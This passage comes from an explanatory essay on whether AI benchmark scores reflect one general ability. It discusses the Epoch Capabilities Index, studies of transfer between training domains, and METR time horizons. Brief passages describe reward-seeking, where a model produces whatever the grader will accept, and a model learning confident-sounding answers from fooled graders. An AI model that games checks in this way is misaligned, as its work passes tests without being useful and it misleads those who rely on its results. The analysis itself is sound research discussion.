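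Krakauer also subtracts the general component from models' scores on five tests and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated. He interprets this as models gaining some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The general component here is close to a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders add up to about zero, and a high one has to be offset by lower ones. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. Krakauer's figure was −0.24, so it is hardly evidence of a trade-off.

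### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. A test that was hard in 2023 may now be so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks, and a model from 2023 would score close to zero on the hardest current tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

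The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose that an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and that the newer one and the latest one both took a hard test. The old and latest models have no test in common, but the model in the middle links them. With hundreds of such links, a program can estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

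expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its value on the index, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with C equal to D should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
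|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

The index can't be evidence that models have a single ability, because the method gives every model one number whether or not they do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed for simplicity that it could. How well that assumption fits the data is more informative. They fitted an early version of the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and it explained 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

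Some of its errors followed a pattern, though. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies had concentrated on different things.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own domain. A system such as AlphaFold couldn't take most of the tests. A drug company therefore needs more than the index to choose a model.

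### The second dimension

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index. The first component captured about half the variation, and all its sizable benchmark weights were positive. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at understanding images and video and at very hard mathematics.

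The analyst who found this combination was puzzled by it until a colleague recognized it as characteristic of Claude. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models had become good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

This is some evidence that skill at one kind of work doesn't always bring skill at others. But the component was weak, and Epoch filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

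### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch's article describes two possible worlds that would each produce a strong first component. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and a developer has to work on each separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of these abilities, and scores still rise together.

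These are extreme versions of the single-ability and assembly views, and AI's history has examples resembling each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, as in the contingent world. When language models became popular, training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised programs at one language task after another, which is closer to the deep world.

In an invented example of the contingent world, a company has a coding team and a law team that share no data or methods. Each team trains its own part of the model, and the company releases a new version every year.

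| Year | Coding score | Law score | Law score if the law team had closed after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 2023 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| 2024 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 2025 | 65 | 60 | 30 |
| 2026 | 80 | 70 | 30 |

The coding and law scores have a correlation of exactly 1, and the first component captures all the variation, even though nothing transfers between the two domains. Without the law team, the law score would have stayed at 30 however good the model became at coding, whereas in the deep world it would have risen anyway. The two worlds therefore differ in the last column, which never appears on a leaderboard because it describes models that nobody built.

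Epoch says that in the contingent world, every improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for". AI companies could still make progress, because they have a lot of money and can keep buying data and practice problems. The need to buy practice problems would matter more for step two, because there may be no suitable ones for a disease that nobody understands.

### Removing the effect of release dates

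Real models improve with time, like those in the example. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. If a study includes a model from 2020 and one from 2025, the later one will be better at almost everything, and this alone makes test scores correlate. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Studies of human intelligence have no comparable problem because people, unlike AI models, aren't redesigned every year to do better on the tests.

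One remedy is to estimate the score of a typical model from each date and analyse only how far each model is above or below it. In the invented example, every model is exactly on the trend, so every difference would be zero and the apparent general factor would disappear.

In real data, most of the general factor remains after the trend is removed. When Krakauer removed the trend from the 19 models' scores, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on more recent models, using 96 configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard. Each configuration was a model at a particular effort setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of what the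 tests had in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent.

Models that are better at one thing than other models released around the same time tend to be better at other things too. But some of Zhu's 96 configurations were the same model at different effort settings. Letting a model think for longer can raise many of its scores at once, which strengthens the correlations but is not evidence of how its training transferred.

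Scores may also rise together because some models are larger than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. He concludes that the general factor is largely a proxy for size and calls it illusory. But a proxy for size isn't necessarily illusory, because if larger models learned some ability that helped with every task, size would predict the general factor and the ability would still be real.

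Removing the effect of dates has the same weakness. If a single general ability improved by the same amount every year, the scores would rise together exactly as they do in the invented example. Removing the trend would then remove the evidence of that ability, and could make the deep world look contingent.

Differences between companies can also make scores in separate domains rise together. Suppose three companies release models on the same day, and each splits its budget equally between coding and law. The richest company will probably have the best model at both and the poorest the worst at both, even if neither skill helps with the other. Adjusting for release date would not remove this correlation, because all three models have the same date. The correlations that Krakauer and Zhu found after their adjustments could partly reflect differences in money and competence between companies.

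A better comparison would be between models of the same date and similar cost whose developers had different priorities. If one company spent far more of its budget on coding than its rivals did, then in the deep world its model should also do better in law and mathematics. Claude is strong at agentic tasks but not equally strong in mathematics, which favours the contingent world. This is only a rough test, because companies rarely publish how they divide their training budgets.

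### Unusual tasks

Another way to tell the two worlds apart, proposed in Epoch's article, is to give models an unusual task that no developer has trained them for. In the deep world, the models with the highest general scores should also do best on this task, while in the contingent world general scores should have little connection to performance on it. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention than tests on which they do well, which would make published tests a biased sample.

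Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this test by adapting three tasks that psychologists use to study the brain:

- In a matrix test, the model works out which pattern is missing from a three-by-three grid.
- In a search task, it looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes that it has already ruled out.
- In a card-sorting task, it learns a rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule later changes without warning.

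Companies have little commercial reason to train models for these tasks. Yet across ten models, each model's average score on the tasks correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. This favours the deep world, although ten models is a small sample and some were newer than others. The tasks also require skills that companies do train, such as reading a long record of earlier moves and following instructions.

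The results were different when the tasks used images. Models' scores on the image version of the matrix test had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). On the search task, adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, though the description contained no new information. GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning but couldn't reliably apply it to pictures. A person who understands the search task can do it about equally well with or without the description.

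A model's general ability may not help much on a new task if the task also requires a separate skill, such as reading images, that the model learned less well. A scientist can't assume that a model that is good at written biology questions will also be good at interpreting microscope slides.

### Tests based on what tasks require

The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, explains that factor analysis can't reveal an ability that every current model has, or that every model lacks, because a factor, like g in people, reflects only differences among those tested.

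A strong general factor is therefore compatible with very uneven ability. Suppose all models are excellent at written exams and poor at spatial puzzles, but better models are slightly better at both. Scores on the two kinds of test would correlate strongly, even though every model had the same large gap between them. Many people have roughly the opposite profile and find visual puzzles easy but graduate-level science questions impossible. A scale that ranks models well may therefore not work at all for comparing them with people.

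The team's own method, published in *Nature* in 2026, starts from the tasks instead of from correlations. The team defines 18 abilities in advance, including several kinds of reasoning, attention, and knowledge of different sciences, and rates every test question for how much of each ability it requires. A question about a drug dose, for example, might require a lot of medical knowledge, a little arithmetic and hardly any abstract reasoning. The team then measures how a model's success falls as each requirement rises, and uses the resulting profile of 18 abilities to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

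The predictions were fairly good. Given one question that GPT-4o had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For kinds of task not used to build the profile, the figure was still 85 per cent. The 15 models in the study are old by current standards, and the most capable is OpenAI's o1.

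If one ability determined everything, a single number for each model should predict its results about as well as a profile of several abilities does. The ADeLe Team, which has an interest in the conclusion because it designed the method, says that profiles predict substantially better. Zhu found a smaller effect of the same kind with a different method, predicting models' scores on four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional tasks, from their scores on other benchmarks. Using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores had a variance of 1. With another family of prediction methods, one factor predicted better than three, so the result isn't robust.

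The truth may well be between the two worlds. A model could have a few abilities that help in many domains, such as following a long argument, and still need separate knowledge and practice in each. That would explain why one number predicts most scores fairly well but a profile seems to predict them better. A model with excellent general reasoning could then fail on a particular disease because it lacked one piece of biological knowledge.

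Even a perfect profile would describe a model only as it was built, so it couldn't show whether the model's skill at law came from training in law or in code. To find out, researchers have to change what a model trains on and see which of its other skills change too.

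## Whether training in one domain improves others

Redoing a large model's pretraining for each experiment on transfer would cost too much, so researchers usually take an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), train it further in one domain and measure how its scores change in others. These experiments show what a few hundred to tens of thousands of extra problems add to a model already trained on text about almost everything, so they leave open what a model trained only on mathematics could do in medicine.

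### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models from various developers. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not transfer those gains to other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained by imitation, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

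To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 problems, all in mathematics. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning, to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Both copies became far better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the score rose from 13 to 52 per cent with imitation and to 56 per cent with reinforcement learning. Outside mathematics, only the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved. On a coding test, imitation lowered the score from 30 to 22 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, the average fell from 46 to 21 per cent with imitation and rose to 53 with reinforcement learning.

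The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, which mostly makes some of its existing habits more common. Imitation pushes it towards all of another model's habits, including those that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. For example, Huan and colleagues asked both copies for a resignation email and counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. The copy trained by reinforcement learning produced 14. The copy trained by imitation produced 158, including a "Hmm" and six instances of "Wait", as if it were working through a competition problem.

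The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that training on the model's own output is what matters, whether the signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. This is a good explanation of why reinforcement learning does less damage to other skills, but it doesn't explain why practice at mathematics should make a model better at code.

### A score for transfer

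Huan and colleagues summarise their results with a Transferability Index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the old score. They then average the relative gains within each group of tests:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index above zero means that scores outside mathematics rose on average along with those in mathematics. These are the results for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, with the four tests that need little reasoning as the second group:

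| Group | Test | Old score | New score | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Little reasoning | CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| Little reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
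| Little reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| Little reasoning | HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average relative gain is 175.9 per cent in mathematics and 51.6 per cent in the other group, so the index is 100 × 51.6/175.9, or 29.3. Most of the index comes from CoQA, where the old score was so low that a gain of 18 points is an increase of 182 per cent. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

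The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so it can also rise because a model learned less mathematics. A third copy imitated short solutions written without long reasoning, and its AIME 2024 score rose only from 13 to 16 per cent. On four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, its index was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, even though it scored lower than that copy on three of them. The test scores are therefore a better guide to transfer than the index.

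### Which domains gain

Even with reinforcement learning, the gains don't reach every domain. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in coding and one in other subjects. They then tested all three on 16 benchmarks that included law, finance and medicine.

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points on mathematics tests and also got better at code, but its average score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. Both this copy and the one trained on code got worse on the tests of law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of reasoning, since mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence.

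Hu and colleagues found no such loss when they repeated the mathematics training with a model from Meta's Llama family, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. They also compared 18 models from other developers with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains each developer had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the rest. But the changes outside the training domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, so the average is a poor predictor for any one model.

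Oddly, training the third copy on other subjects made it better at mathematics but worse on the tests of law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes exact reasoning. But if that explained the result, the copy should have improved at loosely structured reasoning too.

A more convincing explanation is that mathematics scores improve after almost any extra training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. In their main transfer experiment, they drew 3,000 problems from each domain and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on each domain's problems and another copy on all 18,000.

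| Domain | Example of a task | Did training in other domains help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Yes, especially on easier tests |
| Code | Writing a short program | Yes, especially on easier tests |
| Science | Graduate-level questions | Yes |
| Logic | Grid puzzles | Little |
| Simulation | Predicting a program's output without running it | Little |
| Tables | Questions about financial tables | Little |

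Cheng and colleagues think that pretraining explains the division. The Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training in almost any domain helped them use what they had already learned. Their pretraining probably included much less of the other three kinds of task, so they needed to be trained on those tasks directly.

Both studies suggest that a gain in mathematics is weak evidence of far transfer, because performance in mathematics is so easy to improve. A gain in a domain that pretraining barely covered would be much better evidence, but Cheng and colleagues found few of those. They also found that the copy trained on all six domains did about as well in each as the copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. So conflict between tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues give as a reason to specialise, was not a serious problem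 here, at least with six domains.

The difficulty of the practice problems also mattered. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.8 to 6.3 more points on mathematics tests than it did with the unfiltered problems. But it scored 73 per cent on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, compared with 82 per cent after the unfiltered training.

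### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent can transfer working habits as well as knowledge between domains. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five text-based environments: an online shop, a quiz with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained each copy in one environment and tested it in all five.

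The average copy of the smaller model gained 51 points in the environment it trained in, and the average copy of the larger model gained 41. In the other four environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points respectively. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17 to 78 per cent.

Some pairs of environments did have enough in common for a large gain. The larger model's shopping score rose from 29 to 47 per cent after it trained on the quiz, because it had learned to search for key details, where before it tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box. Training in the grid world cut the shopping score from 29 to 10 per cent. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to rely on the list, which the shop doesn't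 provide. Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that practice transfers through identical elements fits both results, if one adds that a habit learned in one place can do harm in another.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on office tasks improved its coding. The researchers used the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems and web browsers, often several at once. None of the tasks was software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

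| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (using many software tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work on a command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Mehta and colleagues also compared how the model worked before and after training. In one office task, the original model listed 44 books, reread its own list and declared the library catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3 per cent of attempts, up from 37.5 per cent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as the original. Checking results is useful in both kinds of work, so this looks like a general habit that carried over.

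But the experiment can't establish where the habit came from. Kimi K2.6 may check its work more carefully than the original model, which could have picked up the habit by imitating it on office tasks. The reward also favoured effort, because an attempt that met few of a task's requirements could still earn up to 40 per cent of the full reward if the model used enough different tools and finished normally. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving up less often. The training tasks also included command-line work, so Terminal-Bench 2 was not very different from them. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once and say they can't attribute the gains to either stage. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result.

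### Four explanations of transfer

Training in one domain could improve a model's results in others because the model learns how to present an answer, works for longer, uses knowledge from pretraining more reliably, or learns reasoning steps that many domains share. Only the last explanation is close to what the single-ability view predicts.

#### Answer format

A model fresh from pretraining often scores lower than its knowledge would allow, because it rambles or puts the answer where the marking program doesn't check. Any training that rewards a clear final answer can fix this. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the score on a planning test rose from 11 per cent to between 65 and 69 per cent for all three copies, including the one whose AIME scores had hardly improved. All three kinds of mathematics training probably taught the model to give an answer in a form that the test accepted,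 since they are unlikely to have taught planning equally well.

Answer format can also hide transfer. Cheng and colleagues tested other developers' models on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. Two models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1 per cent or less, while Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on all six domains from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, scored 39 per cent. But the test gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn more than 1 per cent. The models trained on mathematics may have failed to write the answer as required, in which case their scores are poor evidence of their ability at logic. In their own transfer experiment, Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by continuing each run until its scores stopped rising. They also found the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter model, which was better at following instructions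 from the start.

#### Longer working

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, only on four kinds of logic puzzle and then tested it on mathematics. The model first learned to imitate solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then went through one of two versions of reinforcement learning. One version rewarded correct boards and gave partial credit for nearly correct ones. The other added a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

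| Training on puzzles | AIME 2025, single attempt | Hard olympiad problems, single attempt | Hard olympiad problems, best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Imitation | 27.0% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then ordinary rewards | 29.6% | 2.8% | 29% |
| Imitation, then rewards with the bonus | 28.5% | 3.2% | 36% |

The last column counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The rise from 16 to 36 per cent is impressive for a model that had no extra mathematics training, but a single attempt still failed about 97 per cent of the time. The extra solutions are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.

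Most of the gain on AIME came from imitation, which had transferred badly in the experiment on Qwen3. The models' starting points may explain the difference. OLMo 3 had not yet learned to work at length, and its attempts at hard problems contained about three identifiable steps on average. After it imitated the puzzle solutions, its attempts contained about 20. A model can learn from puzzles to work at length and then do so in mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues tested only mathematics and more puzzles, so they would have missed any damage to performance on tasks that need no reasoning.

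Longer answers can't explain every gain. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on one domain at a time, its answers got longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tables, even as it learned to solve more of the problems.

#### Knowledge from pretraining

If a model can already solve a problem once in 50 attempts, training may only make the successful approach more common. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by giving the original model many attempts at the AIME. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model was much better than the original on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the original caught up. They also describe other researchers' experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

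By contrast, after practising house puzzles, Cheng and colleagues' models solved puzzles of that kind that the original models had failed in repeated attempts. The clearest apparent new skill in their study therefore came from practice in the same domain. The gains in mathematics after training in other domains are easier to explain as better use of old knowledge.

The puzzle experiment is some evidence that this explanation doesn't cover every case, since the trained model solved many more olympiad problems than the original even when both had 32 attempts. But 32 attempts may be too few, because the original model in the AIME comparison needed 64 to catch up.

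#### Shared steps of reasoning

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a program to label each part of a solution by what it does, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or going back to try something else. Before OLMo 3 was trained to imitate puzzle solutions, its attempts at hard olympiad problems contained 0.1 checks on average. Afterward, they contained four, along with hypotheses and changes of direction that had been almost absent.

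Ordinary reinforcement learning then roughly doubled the longest runs of computing and checking, but hypotheses became 70 per cent rarer and changes of direction 80 per cent rarer. This makes sense on familiar puzzles, where the first approach usually works, but on hard mathematics the first approach often fails. The bonus for unusual solutions brought back much of the lost behaviour, and the model solved more problems.

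The link between those steps and the extra solutions is weak. With the bonus, the model solved 16 problems that it could not solve after ordinary reinforcement learning. Only three of its 24 correct solutions to these problems contained the patterns of hypothesising and changing direction that the explanation depends on, so the other 21 need some other explanation. These patterns were still more common in the correct solutions than in its failed attempts (8 of 488). Mehta and colleagues observed more frequent testing, which is similar evidence from a very different kind of work, with similar doubts about the cause.

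Each of the four explanations probably accounts for some of the gains. Together they suggest that transfer comes more from a small set of working habits that help a model use what it has already learned than from a growing general ability. Such habits could be valuable in medicine, where a model may have been trained on two relevant findings without ever connecting them, but they can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

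### Why variety might matter

Training on many different tasks might produce more general habits than training on a few. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments over those that work in only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified model, in which a general strategy can win even when it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough.

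An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 1,200 rounds, and each environment has a shortcut that earns rewards only there. One general strategy, such as checking the result, earns rewards everywhere. Each shortcut starts with a weight of 1,000, and the general strategy starts with a weight of 1. A strategy's weight grows by 1% in each round where it can earn a reward.

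| Environments | Rounds for each shortcut | Final weight of each shortcut | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | about 390,000 | about 150,000 |
| 100 | 12 | about 1,100 | about 150,000 |

With two environments, the shortcuts stay ahead. With 100, no shortcut gets enough practice to compete.

Several experiments fit the prediction. When Mehta and colleagues trained their model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, its performance did not improve and then got worse. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened and then levelled off as training on mathematics continued. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes training agents on tasks that span several environments, then testing them on outside benchmarks. Across three sizes of Qwen3 model, the trained agents matched or beat the originals on every benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter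 model's score on a planning benchmark rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

A direct test would train models on the same number of problems spread over more domains, then test them in a domain left out of all the training. None of these results comes from such a test. Cheng and colleagues came closest, by taking models trained on all 92,000 problems and testing them on two benchmarks outside the six domains. Their 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on both than the best rival with narrower training. Their 32-billion-parameter model matched its best rival on one and was clearly ahead on the other, at 34 per cent to 29.

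Under this theory, the general strategy need not be useful. Van der Weij and colleagues and *Physics of RL* are both concerned with reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will accept and produces that. Reward-seeking would raise scores in every domain with an automatic check, so it could look like broad transfer. But it would not help with a disease, because an answer can pass the check without curing the patient.

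### From small models to frontier models

These experiments are a better guide to the direction of transfer in the best current models than to its amount. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, and most began with low scores. Some of their gains came from learning to present an answer or to work at length, which frontier models already do, so the same extra training would probably add less to them.

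On the other hand, larger models have more knowledge from pretraining that reinforcement learning can bring out. On the AIME, Cheng and colleagues' original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. This suggests that reinforcement learning may add more to stronger models.

Larger models don't seem to transfer more broadly, at least within the range tested. Xi and colleagues found almost the same small gain in unfamiliar environments for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that the gain from size was greater inside the training domains than outside them.

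Nearly all these experiments also used Qwen models or models derived from them. This is a serious weakness because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, an effect that Cheng and colleagues report is much weaker in other model families. In Hu and colleagues' study, the Llama model improved slightly outside mathematics while the Qwen-based model got worse, so even the direction of a small effect can depend on the starting model.

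The biggest difference is that a frontier company trains its model on many domains at once, with far more problems than any of these studies used. The company needs to know how much practice a new domain takes after all the others, which can't be learned from an experiment with 3,000 problems from one domain. It could find out by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether the practice problems include, say, chemistry. If the version without chemistry problems did nearly as well in chemistry, that would support the single-ability view far more strongly than any of the small experiments does.

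## Whether skill on checkable problems extends to matters of judgement

A program can check the answers to most chemistry problems, but not whether a line of research is promising or a legal strategy is wise. For work like this, step two depends on whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's judgement.

### Why reinforcement learning needs quick checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns very little from each attempt, because an answer may contain thousands of tokens and the automatic check doesn't show which of them mattered. The method therefore needs an enormous number of graded attempts.

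Suppose a company has 1,000 problems and its model attempts each one 16 times a round for 100 rounds, producing 1.6 million answers to mark. A program that takes one second per answer can mark them all in about an hour and a half on 300 computers. An expert who takes half an hour per answer would need 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work.

The verdicts also have to be accurate, because training pushes the model towards whatever the check accepts. An examiner who is fooled by confident writing in one report out of twenty does little harm when marking a class of students. But if the same examiner marks a million of a model's attempts during training, the model is rewarded for sounding confident often enough that it learns to do so.

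The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds the condition that attempts must be easy to repeat many times. A sales negotiation may produce a clear result within a day, because the customer either signs or doesn't. But a company can't have a thousand copies of a model negotiate with the same customer, each starting from the beginning. With a programming task, it can restore the files and start again as often as it likes.

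Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that tasks vary in how easy they are to check, so the usual training techniques still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer. For example, a company could pay lawyers to write a detailed marking scheme and have a second model apply it to millions of answers. This would be quick and cheap, but it would reward agreement with the scheme, which is only a proxy for good legal advice.

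Even in programming, proxies for quality can be unreliable. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing bugs in real software. So even on a standard checkable task, much of what makes the work useful is a matter of judgement.

### METR's time horizons

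The best-known measure of progress on checkable work is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes how long the job would take a person, not how long the model can keep working. To estimate it, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

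chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour.

Horizons have grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes for the original GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The second figure is uncertain, with a range from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its collection, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of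 the tasks stayed the same.

METR published a larger revision in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the earlier doubling time as four months and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on two tests of judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, they rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

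METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a model can clear the bar without designing useful evaluations. On that reading, models have improved a good deal at this task but are still not much help with it.

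A count of useful designs is a poor way to track that improvement. Suppose a design is useful only if it avoids ten separate faults. A model that avoids each fault 50 per cent of the time will produce a useful design about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent, it will succeed about once in nine attempts, so someone who reads five of its designs will probably find none that are useful. At 95 per cent, most of its designs will be useful. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes the general point that ability at hard-to-check work may build up unseen and then appear suddenly. This is a reason not to read much into a score of zero, but it is not evidence that a breakthrough is near.

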